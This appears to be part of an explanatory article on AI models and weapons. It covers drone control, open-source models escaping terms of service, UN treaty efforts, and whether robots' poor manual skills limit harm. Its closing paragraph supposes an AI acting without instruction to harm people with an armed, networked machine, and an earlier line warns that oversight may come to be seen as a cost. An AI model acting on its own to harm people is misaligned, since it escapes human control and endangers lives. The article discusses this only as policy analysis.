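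The line between coordinating drones and operating weapons may be clear in a contract but is less clear in practice, because a model that decides where armed drones fly also affects what they can attack. Anthropic says autonomous weapons need human oversight because current models aren't reliable enough to work without it. This argument weakens as models improve. The Project Pilot study warns that once models are reliable, organisations will feel pressure to treat oversight as a cost.

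Terms of service also work only where the developer controls access. OpenAI could cut off one customer because the model ran on its computers. Gizmodo points out that people could use open-source models for the same purpose, and nobody can withdraw those once downloaded. No specific treaty fills this gap. Mediafax reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a treaty banning weapons that can select and attack targets without direct human control. Countries are discussing the matter under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

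### Is the embodiment gap a barrier to harm?

One reason to treat the embodiment gap as a real barrier is that a humanoid would be an unreliable and expensive way to cause harm. Nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose model operating a hand-held weapon through a humanoid. The failures described so far suggest that this is because models have trouble controlling fingers, fitting parts closely together and working in unfamiliar buildings. According to Channel 24, leasing a commercial Phantom humanoid costs about $100,000 a year, and governments pay roughly $300,000 to buy a military one.

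The opposing argument is that operating a weapon doesn't require a humanoid. Pathak himself makes a version of this argument. According to Mediafax, he says that an army that merely wants to destroy a target already has cheaper and more effective weapons, such as missiles, and that humanoids are for missions that require more care. Machines designed for software control are the best suited to it, and engineers have already solved pointing and balancing for them, so the model has to write or direct a program, which is what it does best.

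This second argument is stronger for machines that already exist in large numbers. Even so, language models may not add much danger, because specialised software could already do most of these jobs before language models existed. Anthropic acknowledges that there are known algorithms for every part of its drone task. The skill was in finding suitable ones, adapting them and making them work together. A model that does this reduces the need for an expert, so the added risk is greatest from people who have a machine but don't know how to program it, and smallest from armies, which can hire engineers.

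To cause harm with a weapon, an AI acting without anyone's instruction would need access to an armed machine, and somebody would have had to build, load and charge that machine. Robots still do such manual work poorly outside places built for them. The embodiment gap therefore limits an AI without human help more than it limits a person who uses an AI. It offers little protection where people have already armed a machine, connected it to a network and left it running, because they have done the physical work for the AI.
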